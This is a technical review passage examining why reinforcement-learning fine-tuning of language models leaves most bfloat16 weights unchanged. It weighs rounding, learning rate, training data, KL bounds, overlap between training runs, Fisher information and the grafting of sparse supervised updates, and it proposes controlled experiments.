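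One reported run used a learning rate of 0.000001 for 320 training steps, with four optimizer updates per step, or 1,280 in total. If each update moved a weight by the learning rate in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.00128. That is about ten times the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values near 0.02, so nearly every weight in the model would end with a new bfloat16 value.

Zhu and colleagues infer that RL has a consistent bias, which sends the larger movements to some parts of the network and only tiny ones to the rest. But cancellation could also leave most weights unchanged. If the gradient on a weight is pure noise, its steps go back and forth, and its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates:

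steady direction: distance = η · N

pure noise: typical distance = η · √N

Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of updates. After 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, pure noise would typically move a weight by about 0.000036. A weight of 0.02 must move by 0.000061 to round to a new value, so about 91% of weights of that size would end the run unchanged.

With a learning rate of 0.00002 and everything else the same, the typical distance is 0.00072, and only about 7% of those weights would be unchanged. Changing only the learning rate, and not the data or the loss, could therefore produce a difference about as large as that between the public RL and SFT models.

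A model can't learn from pure noise, and real weights vary in size, so the calculation shows only that noise and rounding are enough to produce a sparse update, even when training uses master weights and doesn't favor any part of the network.

Rounding and noise alone would change small weights more often than large ones, but among weights of the same size, they would change different ones in each run. Zhu and colleagues argue for a bias because separate runs from the same model tend to change the same weights. Counting the changed weights would not reveal this overlap.

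### Learning from the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the training data is the main cause. They conjecture that updates are sparse when the model was already likely to give the training answers, because the policy then needs to change less. They call such data "in-distribution". On-policy RL always uses in-distribution data, since the model itself generates the answers. A preference method such as DPO can use it too if the developers first run SFT on the same data, which makes the answers likely before DPO begins. This would explain why some DPO models have sparse updates even though their training answers came from a fixed dataset.

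Models trained with SFT on familiar data, or with DPO on unfamiliar data, provide a test of this idea. SFT normally gives a dense update, but two models trained with SFT on their own accepted answers kept 91.2% and 69.4% of their weights unchanged. DPO gave a dense update in two models trained on unfamiliar answers, leaving only 6.8% and 7.7% of their weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% and 95.2% in the two Tulu 3 models trained with DPO.

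| Method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written by people or other models | 6% to 15% |
| SFT | The model's own, filtered for correctness | 69.4% and 91.2% |
| DPO | Familiar from earlier SFT | 81.4% and 95.2% |
| DPO | Unfamiliar | 6.8% and 7.7% |

These figures show that the training method alone doesn't determine sparsity, since both SFT and DPO can produce either sparse or dense updates. The figures fit Mukherjee and colleagues' conjecture, but without matched learning rates they don't isolate the effect of the data. The table compares models from different training recipes, which can differ in learning rate and run length as well as data. Developers who use rejection sampling as a simpler substitute for RL have good reason to copy RL's low learning rate, which would make the update sparse wherever the answers came from. A high learning rate or a long run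 could also make a DPO update dense, even on familiar answers.

The conjecture also needs a mechanism that works with Adam. Adam takes steps of about the same size whether gradients are large or small, so even if familiar answers give small gradients, that alone would not explain why more weights stay unchanged. The step size does depend on whether successive gradients agree in direction, and the source of the answers could strongly affect that agreement.

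Suppose a model samples answers from itself and runs SFT on all of them, good and bad. The gradient of the average log-probability is then exactly zero:

Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sum is over all possible answers y, and ∇ is the gradient. The probabilities of the answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so no change to the weights can raise all of them. A single batch contains only a few answers, so its gradient isn't zero, but over many batches the gradients average to zero. A weight trained this way would move back and forth and end up close to where it began.

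Filtering the answers for correctness adds a consistent direction to the updates. The average gradient becomes the gradient of log P, where P is the total probability the model gives to answers that pass the filter. Log P has less room to increase when the model is already right most of the time.

When the answers come from another source, the updates do not cancel on average. They keep moving the model towards that source's way of writing, including its vocabulary and formatting, until the model has learned to imitate it. Steps in the same direction add up in the master weights, which then cross rounding boundaries much sooner. The training data could therefore affect sparsity by changing the direction of the steps, even if the learning rate keeps their size the same.

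Two tests of this held the learning rate constant, and neither found much effect. Miahi and Belilovsky deliberately made their GRPO data stale by generating new answers only once every 32 steps, so some answers came from a version of the model 31 steps old. More than 98.5% of the weights were still unchanged at each step. But 31 small steps don't change a model much, so even the oldest answers were close to what the current model would have written. Miahi and Belilovsky also counted changes over single steps and short intervals, where a difference in direction has little time to build up.

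The distillation runs by Piskorz and colleagues were the stronger test of the conjecture, which predicts sparser updates when the student writes the answers than when the teacher does. In these runs, updates were at least as sparse when the teacher wrote the answers.

Their results may depend on the number format, however. Without master weights, a weight can change only if a single step is large enough, so the share of weights below the cutoff of 256 times the learning rate should predict how many change over the whole run. At their higher learning rate, 0.00005, the cutoff is 0.0128. The median weight in a related Llama model that Miahi and Belilovsky measured is 0.0121, so about half the weights should change, and 40% to 48% did in the distillation runs. At the lower rate, 0.00001, the cutoff is 0.0026. In the same Llama model, 5% of weights are smaller than 0.0011, which suggests that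 about 12% are smaller than 0.0026. In the distillation runs, 10% to 15% changed.

The match could be a coincidence, but training without master weights would produce it. If the experiment trained without them, it could not have detected an effect of the data on direction, because rounding would discard each small step before the next one could add to it.

### Keeping the policy close to a reference model

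Many RL set-ups use a KL penalty to discourage the policy from drifting away from a reference model, but this penalty makes almost no difference to how many weights stay unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. In their main table, PRIME and an ORPO model used no KL penalty, and both left about 77% of their weights unchanged. Gradient clipping also had little effect.

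Adam makes both results less surprising. A KL penalty adds a second term to the gradient and so changes its direction, but Adam rescales the result, so the step remains about as large as the learning rate allows. Clipping multiplies every gradient in a batch by the same factor. If that factor were the same at every step, it would appear in both of Adam's running averages and cancel out.

### A bound on each policy update

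Zhu and colleagues argue in two propositions that RL keeps each policy update small even without an explicit penalty, and that a small change in the policy implies a small change in the weights. They call the first effect a "KL leash."

The first compares one update with an ideal one. Suppose the current policy is π, and take a reference policy q that gives every answer some probability. Reweight q so that answers with a higher reward R become more likely:

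q̃(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

The constant β sets how strongly the reweighted policy q̃ stays near q. This is the best possible policy for an objective that adds up the expected reward and a KL penalty of strength β. A real model may not be able to represent q̃ exactly, so let π⁺ be the policy within its reach that comes closest to q̃, in the sense of minimizing KL(q̃ ‖ π⁺). The proposition is that, for a small enough update,

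KL(π⁺ ‖ π) ≤ (1 + a vanishing error) · KL(q̃ ‖ π)

So if the ideal policy is close to the current one, the update can't move the model much farther than that. The proof assumes that the log-probabilities are smooth functions of the weights with bounded second derivatives, and that the loss curves upward around the solution in every direction the weights move. It also assumes that the update finds the closest policy to q̃, whereas a real optimizer only takes a step toward that policy.

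For RL methods without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues rely on ratio clipping. PPO, GRPO and related methods compare each token's probability under the new and old policies, and they stop rewarding changes once the ratio of new to old is outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If every ratio stays within 1 ± c, the KL divergence for each token is at most of order c, and for small steps it is of order c². However, clipping only removes the incentive to leave the range, so updates made for other tokens can still push a ratio outside it.

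The second proposition turns a limit on the policy into a limit on the weights. It uses the Fisher information F, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in each direction in weight space. For a small weight update Δ, the KL divergence is approximately half of ΔᵀFΔ. Assume that the divergence is at most K, and that the sensitivity is at least some positive number μ in every direction in which the update moves. Then

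K ≥ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ ≥ ½ · μ · ‖Δ‖²

and therefore

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

up to an error that vanishes as K shrinks. ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes. If K is 0.0001 and μ is 0.01, for example, the length is at most about 0.14.

The usefulness of the bound depends on μ, which Zhu and colleagues did not measure because, they note, measuring this kind of sensitivity takes too much computation for large models that write long answers. A language model's weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on its output. If an update includes such directions, μ is close to zero and the bound allows a very large update. If the update moves the weights in a direction with no effect at all, the assumption fails.

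Even a tight bound on an update's length wouldn't make the update sparse. In a model with a billion weights, an update of length 0.001 could change one weight by 0.001 and leave the others alone, so that nearly every entry is zero, or it could change every weight by about 0.00000003, so that no entry is zero.

Rounding can turn the second kind of update into zeros. A change of 0.00000003 is about two thousand times too small to alter a stored bfloat16 weight of 0.02, so almost all of the update would disappear. Zhu and colleagues call this the precision gate. In a single training step, a stored weight changes only if its update is at least about half the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values. With master weights, a smaller update can also change the stored weight if earlier updates have already brought the master weight close to a rounding boundary.

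It is also unclear how much of the argument is specific to RL. The second proposition holds for any small policy change, including one made by an SFT step at a low learning rate. The first proposition does distinguish RL from SFT, because it treats the ideal policy as a reweighted version of a reference policy. When that reference is close to the current model, each RL update has a nearby target, whereas the example answers in SFT may be far from anything the model would write. But Adam doesn't take shorter steps just because the target is nearby. A nearby target is more likely to matter over many steps, since the gradients stop pointing in a consistent direction once the model reaches it.

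A limit on each step also doesn't limit the total change over a run. Zhu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence during a run without a KL penalty and found that it grew steadily. Over 1,000 steps in the same direction, the total change could be 1,000 times as large as the change from one step, so the per-step limit doesn't explain why RL's steps don't add up to a dense update.

### How the causes fit together

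The explanations apply to different stages of the same process. RL's instability leads developers to choose a low learning rate, which under Adam largely sets how far each weight can move in one step. The data and the reward influence how often successive steps agree in direction, and so how far a weight moves over the whole run. Rounding to bfloat16 then determines whether that movement changes the stored value. The same movements would produce a dense update in a finer format, and a high enough learning rate would make most of them large enough to register in bfloat16.

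Rounding is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Two groups found nearly dense changes in the gradients or the 32-bit weights but sparse changes in the bfloat16 weights, and training fully in 32-bit removed the sparsity. There is also good evidence that the learning rate has a large effect. The role of the data is less certain, because the comparisons that show a large difference may not have used matching learning rates, and the one that did may have used a number format that would hide the difference. The bound on each policy update is the least informative explanation, because it doesn't specify which entries of the update are zero and depends on a sensitivity that none of these studies measured.

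An experiment to separate the causes would train several copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Some copies would learn from their own correct answers and others from a different model's correct answers. Half of each group would also train on wrong answers, with a loss that makes those answers less likely. This would separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of negative examples, which ordinary comparisons of SFT and RL change at the same time. The experiment would then repeat all the runs at a typical RL learning rate and a typical SFT one.

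Researchers would need to keep 32-bit master weights during training and save them. They could then divide each weight's final distance from its starting point by the total length of its steps. A ratio near 1 would mean that nearly all the steps went in the same direction, and a ratio near 0 that they mostly cancelled out. If the learning rate and rounding explain everything, the ratios and the share of unchanged bfloat16 weights should be about the same whether the answers come from the model itself or from another model. If the data matter in the way that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, training on another model's answers should give higher ratios and denser updates at the same learning rate. If the source of the answers makes no difference but negative examples do, the cause would be RL's loss, which neither the distillation experiment nor the comparison of public models could show.

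## Which weights change, and how consistently

RL changes some weights in nearly every layer of a model, and separate runs from the same starting model change many of the same ones. Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. both take this overlap as a sign that the pretrained model steers RL towards particular weights. But in every run, the bfloat16 values of small weights change more easily than those of large ones, and this alone could produce most of the overlap.

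### Changes in nearly every layer

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The attention part uses query, key, value and output matrices (Q, K, V and O), and the MLP usually has three more. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the update sparsity of each matrix in a DPO model and a PRIME model, and found similar levels in almost all of them. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system for RL over decentralized networks, reports the same pattern for single training steps, with almost every matrix receiving updates but only a few entries changing in each.

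Wu and colleagues compared RL and SFT models with 7 billion weights. Both methods made most of their changes in the intermediate layers and few in the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. SFT substantially changed the output head, the final matrix that gives every possible next token a score, while RL rarely did.

Layer normalization is the main exception to the even spread. Its weights rescale the numbers that pass between layers, and both papers found that RL almost never changes them. Wu and colleagues found the same for SFT, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to RL. Rounding is a likely explanation. Normalization weights usually start pretraining at 1, and bfloat16 values just below 1 are 0.0039 apart. At PRIME's learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight near 1 would need about 3,900 steps in the same direction to change, and PRIME trained for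 fewer than 400.

### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

An update can also be simple without being sparse. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that no combination of the other rows can produce them. These two updates show the difference:

```
A = | 1  0  0 |        B = | 1  1  1 |
    | 0  1  0 |            | 1  1  1 |
    | 0  0  1 |            | 1  1  1 |
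```

A changes only three of the nine weights but has the maximum rank of 3. B changes all nine but has rank 1, because every row is a copy of the first. LoRA, a popular and efficient way to fine-tune models, requires the update to have low rank but not to be sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the average rank of the update matrices in four models, trained with DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO, and found that it was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They conclude that RL changes a small set of weights, but that these changes span almost all the dimensions available to each matrix.

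Rank, however, counts a tiny independent direction the same as a large one. Adding 0.0001 to one corner of B raises its rank from 1 to 2, although the matrix has hardly changed. Similarly, if the master weights moved in a smooth, rank-one pattern, rounding to bfloat16 would erase the change at some positions and enlarge it at others, and the result would usually have a much higher rank. A rank of 99% therefore shows that the stored update isn't strictly low-rank, but most of its effect could still come from a few directions.

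*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) provides some evidence that updates in on-policy distillation, where the student model writes the answers, are sparse but concentrated in a few directions. The largest components alone retained most of the gains in reasoning.

### Overlap between training runs

Suppose one run changes 40% of a model's weights, another changes 30%, and 20% of all weights change in both. The overlap is then 50% of the weights changed in the first run and 67% of those changed in the second. If every weight were equally likely to change and the runs were independent, the first figure would be 30%, the share of all weights that the second run changed. Mukherjee and colleagues use this as their chance baseline.

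The comparison covered three pairs of runs. The first pair differed in random seed, the second in training data, and the third in seed, data and algorithm.

| What differed | Run | Weights changed | Share also changed in the other run | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | DPO, seed 42 | 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Seed | DPO, seed 123 | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | DPO on Tulu's preference data | 36.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
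| Data | DPO on PRIME's answers | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | 12.9% | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | PRIME | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlap is 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that transfers at least partly between training set-ups, so developers might find it with an algorithm that needs little compute and reuse it with one that needs more. But only the PRIME run was on-policy, so these figures are better evidence about DPO than about on-policy RL.

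Zhu and colleagues compared five public models trained with on-policy RL, all starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. (In the example above, it would be 20 out of 50, or 0.40.) Across the seven matrices of one middle layer, the average index was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

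The baseline is high because these runs changed a large share of the weights. If two runs each change 60% of a matrix, a Jaccard index of 0.58 means 73% of the weights changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The five runs are also less independent than the paper suggests. Two of the models are versions of ProRL, and the paper lists the same data mixture for both, although it describes the five runs' data as disjoint.

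Zhu and colleagues then mapped how many of the five runs had changed each position. The positions that most runs changed formed stripes along rows in the Q, K and V matrices and along columns in the O matrix. Each row of Q, K or V produces one coordinate inside an attention head, a unit that computes part of the layer's attention, and each column of O multiplies one such coordinate, so the stripes correspond to particular coordinates inside the heads. In a separate run, the pattern was visible by step 240 and remained through step 1,200, while the number of changed weights grew. They saw similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

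### Singular directions and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues explain the shared positions by the structure of the pretrained matrices. They argue that RL avoids the directions that matter most to what a matrix does. To find these directions, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so the first few have the largest effect on a typical input. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1, and its main singular direction is along the first coordinate axis.

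Keeping only the first k pieces gives a simplified, rank-k version of the matrix. The principal weights are the positions with the largest entries in this simplified version. They are often, but not always, large in the original matrix too. If the simplified matrix has 0.030 at some position and the remaining pieces contribute −0.029, the actual weight is 0.001, so it is both principal and small.

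Earlier work on SFT found that disturbing the principal weights sharply damages a model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues therefore use these weights as a proxy for the directions in which a small change changes the loss a lot.

They found that RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and the smallest weights more often. When they excluded the principal weights that were also small, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further. They conclude that RL directs updates away from the principal weights.

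Rounding would produce the same results, since a weight of 0.001 needs to move only a sixteenth as far as one of 0.02 to change its bfloat16 value. Because principal weights tend to be large, fewer of them would change even if RL moved every weight equally far. The small principal weights would be the most likely to change, so leaving them out would lower the overlap, as it did. A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or measure movement in the 32-bit master weights, but the paper does neither.

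The paper also says that SFT targets principal weights, but counting changed positions can't provide much evidence for this when almost every weight has changed. The SFT stage that produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B changed 97.2% of the weights, so any half of the weights must contain between 48.6% and 51.4% of the changed ones, whether or not SFT targets that half.

### How far the main directions turn

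To compare SFT and RL without counting weights, Zhu and colleagues measured the angle between a matrix's main singular directions before and after training, and the change in its singular values. They studied two pipelines in which RL followed SFT, and the UniReason pair, whose SFT and RL models performed similarly on mathematics. RL turned the main directions only slightly and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT changed both more. The directions and values also changed little in RL models trained for agent tasks, such as web research, and in two models trained with preference methods.

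Small updates would produce part of this difference wherever they pointed. A theorem by Wedin limits how far the top k directions can turn:

sin(angle) ≤ ‖Δ‖ / gap

Here ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and the gap is the difference between the matrix's k-th and (k+1)-th singular values. If ‖Δ‖ is 0.01 and the gap is 0.5, the directions can turn by at most about 1.1 degrees. RL usually takes smaller steps than SFT, so it would turn the directions less even if it had no tendency to preserve them.

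A fairer comparison is with a random update of the same size. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, makes this comparison for the singular values. An update to an m × n matrix has m × n components when written in terms of the matrix's singular directions. For a small update, only the components that connect each input direction to its own output direction change the singular values, and there are min(m, n) of these. On average, they therefore make up 1/max(m, n) of a random update's squared length. For a square matrix with 1,536 rows, that is 1/1,536, or about 2.6% of the length before squaring.

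The RL update changed the singular values about as much as a random update would. In a model trained with RL for over 3,000 steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the change in singular values was about 2% of the length of the update, compared with about 32% for the SFT stage before it. On a scale where a random update scores 1, the averages for different types of matrix were between 1.02 and 1.35 for RL and between 89 and 1,364 for SFT. *ISO* concludes that RL shows no strong extra tendency to preserve the singular values.

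This weakens the idea that RL actively avoids changing the spectrum, the full list of singular values. SFT and RL also differed in more than the size of their updates, at least in this pipeline, since SFT put far more of its update into the singular values than a random update would. However, the comparison covers only one SFT stage, which turned a general mathematics model into a reasoning model, a much larger task than in many SFT runs.

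The changes in direction are important to RL's gains, even though they look minor in all of these measurements. In the same paper, restoring an RL model's original singular values while keeping its new directions preserved most of the gains. Restoring the original directions while keeping the new singular values did not give comparable gains.

### What chance overlap should look like

The chance baseline for overlap assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. If some weights are more likely than others to change in every run, independent runs will overlap more than the baseline even when they share nothing else.

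Suppose a model has 100 weights, 50 of which change with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.2. Each run will change about 30 weights in the first group and 10 in the second, or 40 in total. Two independent runs will both change about 18 of the same weights in the first group (50 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 2 in the second (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). They share 20 of their 40 changed weights, an overlap of 50%, compared with 40% under the uniform baseline.

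More generally, if p is a weight's probability of changing, and it is the same in both runs, then

expected overlap = mean of p + (variance of p) / (mean of p)

In the example, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04, so the overlap is 0.4 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.5. The probabilities would need a standard deviation of about 0.30 to produce the 60.5% overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found across seeds, where the mean was 0.367. This would happen, for example, if half the weights had a 66% chance of changing and the other half had a 7% chance.

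Weight size can produce differences that large. In a hypothetical model, the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Training moves every master weight by a random amount, drawn from the same normal distribution for all weights and independently in each run. No weight is treated differently from the others, and the training task plays no part. The only adjustable number is the spread of the movements, which can be set so that each run changes as many weights as the real one did.

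For the comparison across seeds, the movements need a standard deviation of about 0.000037. This is realistic, since pure noise would move a weight about that far in an RL run of 1,280 updates. With movements of this size, a weight between 0.016 and 0.031 has about a 10% chance of changing, while one between 0.004 and 0.008 has about a 68% chance. The table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons, using each paper's rule for when a weight counts as unchanged.

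| Comparison | Measured | Uniform baseline | Weight size and rounding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 60.5% | 36.7% | about 60% |
| Different data, from the side of the Tulu run | 26.7% | 14.6% | about 29% |
| Different data, from the side of the run on PRIME's answers | 67.1% | 36.7% | about 74% |
| Different seed, data and algorithm, from the DPO side | 59.1% | 23.0% | about 60% |
| Different seed, data and algorithm, from the PRIME side | 33.2% | 12.9% | about 34% |
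| Five public models, Q matrix (Jaccard index) | 0.58 | 0.43 | about 0.55 |

Random movement and rounding reproduce almost all of the overlap. They predict slightly too much when the data differ and slightly too little for the five public models. (The last row assumes that each run changed 60% of the matrix, which is roughly what the baseline of 0.43 implies.)

The calculation is rough because real weights don't all follow one bell curve and training doesn't move them all equally far. A close match shows that two runs can overlap this much without a special subnetwork, but it doesn't prove that noise is the cause. A better baseline would group each matrix's actual weights by size and shuffle the changed positions within each group. Any overlap beyond that of the shuffled positions would need another explanation.

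Weight size might also explain the stripes. If some rows of a matrix have smaller weights than others, more of their entries would change in every run. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether the stripes coincide with rows or columns of small weights.

The direction of the changes gives further reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues compared updates from separate RL runs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For two pairs of models, it was close to zero in nearly every layer. One pair included DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is also one of Zhu and colleagues' five models. Two runs can change exactly the same weights and still have a cosine similarity near zero if they move about half of those weights in opposite directions. The runs therefore changed many of the same weights but not in the same way, as one would expect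 if the positions depended on rounding and the directions mostly on noise. The noise could still hide a small component that all the runs share.

### Rotating a layer without changing what it computes

Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the stored weights in some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training, without changing the function the model computes.

Zhu and colleagues applied a rotation and a permutation to a model's attention weights before running RL. The V matrix produces a list of coordinates for each attention head, and the O matrix takes them as input. In the rotation, they multiplied V by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes the coordinates without changing any lengths, and changed O to undo the mixing. In the permutation, they reordered the attention heads consistently across Q, K, V and O. They applied both changes to layer 20 and only the rotation to layer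 25. After running RL, they compared the positions of the weights that RL changed with those from a run on the original model.

The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the unaltered layers. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry causes the shared positions.

The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the model stores its function, since the function itself was the same in both runs. But a rotation also changes the size of the individual weights, so it can't separate geometry from rounding. Take two weights of 0.001 and 0.030 in coordinates that the rotation mixes, and turn them by 45 degrees:

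(0.001 + 0.030) / √2 ≈ 0.0219

(0.030 − 0.001) / √2 ≈ 0.0205

Before the rotation, the small weight needed to move only 0.0000038 to change its stored value, and the large one needed 0.000061. Afterwards, both need 0.000061. The small weight's position is no longer easier to change, so an explanation based on weight size also predicts that the overlap will fall in rotated layers.

Adam scales the step for each stored weight separately, so training a rotated layer isn't the same as training the original and rotating the result. The pattern of movement could therefore change even without rounding.

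The permutation provides even less information because it moves each head's weights to a new place in the matrix. If RL changed the same weights as before, a comparison by position would not show the overlap. Returning the heads to their original order before comparing would fix this, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

A more decisive test would be to save the 32-bit master weights from several runs and compare how far each weight moved. If the same weights moved farthest in every run, properties of the model would be determining which weights RL changes most, independently of rounding. Rounding would have produced the overlap if it disappeared in this comparison.

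### Weights to which the model is sensitive

There is better evidence that the pretrained model influences the gradients. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's answers are to each weight. For weight i, the diagonal Fisher information is

Fᵢ = E[ (slope of log π(y | x) with respect to weight i)² ]

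where the model itself generates the answers y. It depends on the model and the prompts but not on the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that it limits the expected gradient g in RL:

|gᵢ| ≤ (typical spread of the reward) · √Fᵢ

The spread is the root mean square, over prompts, of the reward's standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. It can't exceed 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so a weight with very low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient. A weight with high Fisher information can have a large gradient but need not. The paper derives a similar limit for SFT, but in that limit the first factor measures how far the example answers are from the model's own distribution, and it can be much larger.

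To test the connection, they ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information and by gradient size, using different prompts for each. Before training, the top 1% by Fisher information contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient size, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The Fisher ranking was also stable, as about 73% of the weights that began in its top 1% were still there after 1,000 steps of RL on mathematics.

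These results show a lasting difference between weights that rounding of the stored weights can't explain. However, they concern gradients, while the overlap studies count changed weights. Under Adam, a larger gradient doesn't normally mean a larger step, and how far a weight moves depends more on how often its gradients have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to a single step, not to accumulated changes. They also note that more than one sparse set of weights may support learning, so even if RL consistently changes the same set, training a different one might also have worked.

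## Recovering a supervised skill from a tiny part of the update

SFT changes nearly every weight in a typical model, but the model may need very few of those changes to do what it learned. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) took small models that had learned a task through SFT and copied fewer than 8,500 of the new weights into the original model, which then did the task almost as well as the fully fine-tuned model. Other researchers have since studied much larger models, mostly by discarding 90% or more of an SFT update at random and checking whether the model keeps the skill.

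### How grafting works

Grafting starts from the original weights θ₀, the fine-tuned weights θ₁, and a mask γ that has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone:

grafted weights = γ · θ₁ + (1 − γ) · θ₀ = θ₀ + γ · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The mask multiplies the update weight by weight. A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the original. The goal is to find a mask that has very few ones but still gives a grafted model that does the task.

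Nobody can try every mask, so Panigrahi and colleagues search for a good one. They rank the weights by how far fine-tuning moved them and put the top 0.001% into a starting mask. They then give every weight a score s and pass it through the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The mask becomes

γ = γ_start · (1 − σ(s)) + (1 − γ_start) · σ(s)

A σ(s) near 0 leaves the weight in or out of the mask as it started, and a σ(s) near 1 switches it, so the search can both add weights to the mask and remove them. Every σ(s) starts near 0, and gradient descent then adjusts the scores, but not the weights, to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The search stops after 100 steps, which keeps the mask fairly close to its starting point.

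The final test uses a mask of zeros and ones and new examples of the task, with no retraining. A graft therefore uses only values that ordinary fine-tuning had produced.

### Results on small models

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills in missing words rather than writing text. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. They used SGD with either 64 or 4,096 examples per class and repeated each run on five random samples of the data. They froze the word embeddings, which left about 85 million weights to train. The masks contained at most 0.01% of these weights.

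These are three of the results with 4,096 examples per class:

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.3% | 92.4% | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 88.0% | 84.7% | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 81.8% | 78.0% | 14.8 | 1.5 |

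Grafting recovers at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task when there are 4,096 examples per class. With 64 examples, it recovers only 93% or 94% on three of the tasks, although the paper claims at least 95% on every task.

The ratio can also overstate recovery, because it counts accuracy that a model could get by guessing. Grafting a random 0.01% of the weights gives 50.7% on QNLI, which is about chance. Measured from that baseline, the learned graft recovers 91% of the gain from fine-tuning. On SST-2, where a random graft already scores 77.8%, the learned graft recovers all of the gain.

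Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure is right 90% of the time. The fine-tuned models had learned their training examples perfectly and were overconfident on new ones, while the grafted models had too few changed weights to do this. Having few trainable weights doesn't alone explain the difference in calibration. On four tasks, LoRA had an average calibration error of 7.3 points when its trainable weights numbered 0.05% of the model's total, compared with 2.7 for grafts of 0.05%. The grafts also did better on some related tasks. For example, the QNLI graft scored 80.1% on a simplified version of SNLI, another test of whether one sentence implies another, compared with 62.1% for the full QNLI model. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that grafting captures the core of the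 skill and leaves out quirks of the dataset.

Harder cases needed larger masks. With 50,000 examples per class, the masks grew to 0.03% of the weights. In the smallest GPT-2, which generates text, they grew to 0.05%, or up to 42,500 weights. Even then, performance on three of the twelve tasks was slightly below the 95% mark.

### Choosing which weights to copy

Panigrahi and colleagues found that copying only the weights that moved farthest worked much worse than using the learned mask, especially when the mask was small. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) found the same on twelve language tasks in *Localize-and-Stitch*. A large change to one weight can affect the task much less than a small change to another. Distance is still a useful hint, since many of the weights that moved farthest remained in the final mask.

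Another option is to copy the weights with the highest Fisher information, those to which the original model's outputs are most sensitive. All the masks in this table contain 0.01% of the weights:

| Task | Learned mask | Highest Fisher information | Random mask | Overlap of learned and Fisher masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 77.8% | 9.2% |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 91.1% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 7.6% |
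| QNLI | 84.7% | 65.1% | 50.7% | 8.1% |

The overlap is a Jaccard index, so 9.2% means that two masks of equal size share about a sixth of their weights. So on SST-2, two largely different sets of weights each recover most of the skill. On QNLI, the choice of weights matters far more at this mask size. With ten times as many weights, the Fisher mask reaches 81.3% on QNLI and the learned mask reaches 86.0%, although their overlap falls to 4.8%.

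The learned masks favoured the middle layers, and within them the value matrices, the first MLP matrix and the layer-normalization weights. This pattern may not hold for current models, since SFT hardly changed the normalization weights in those Wu and colleagues compared.

### Why the optimizer matters

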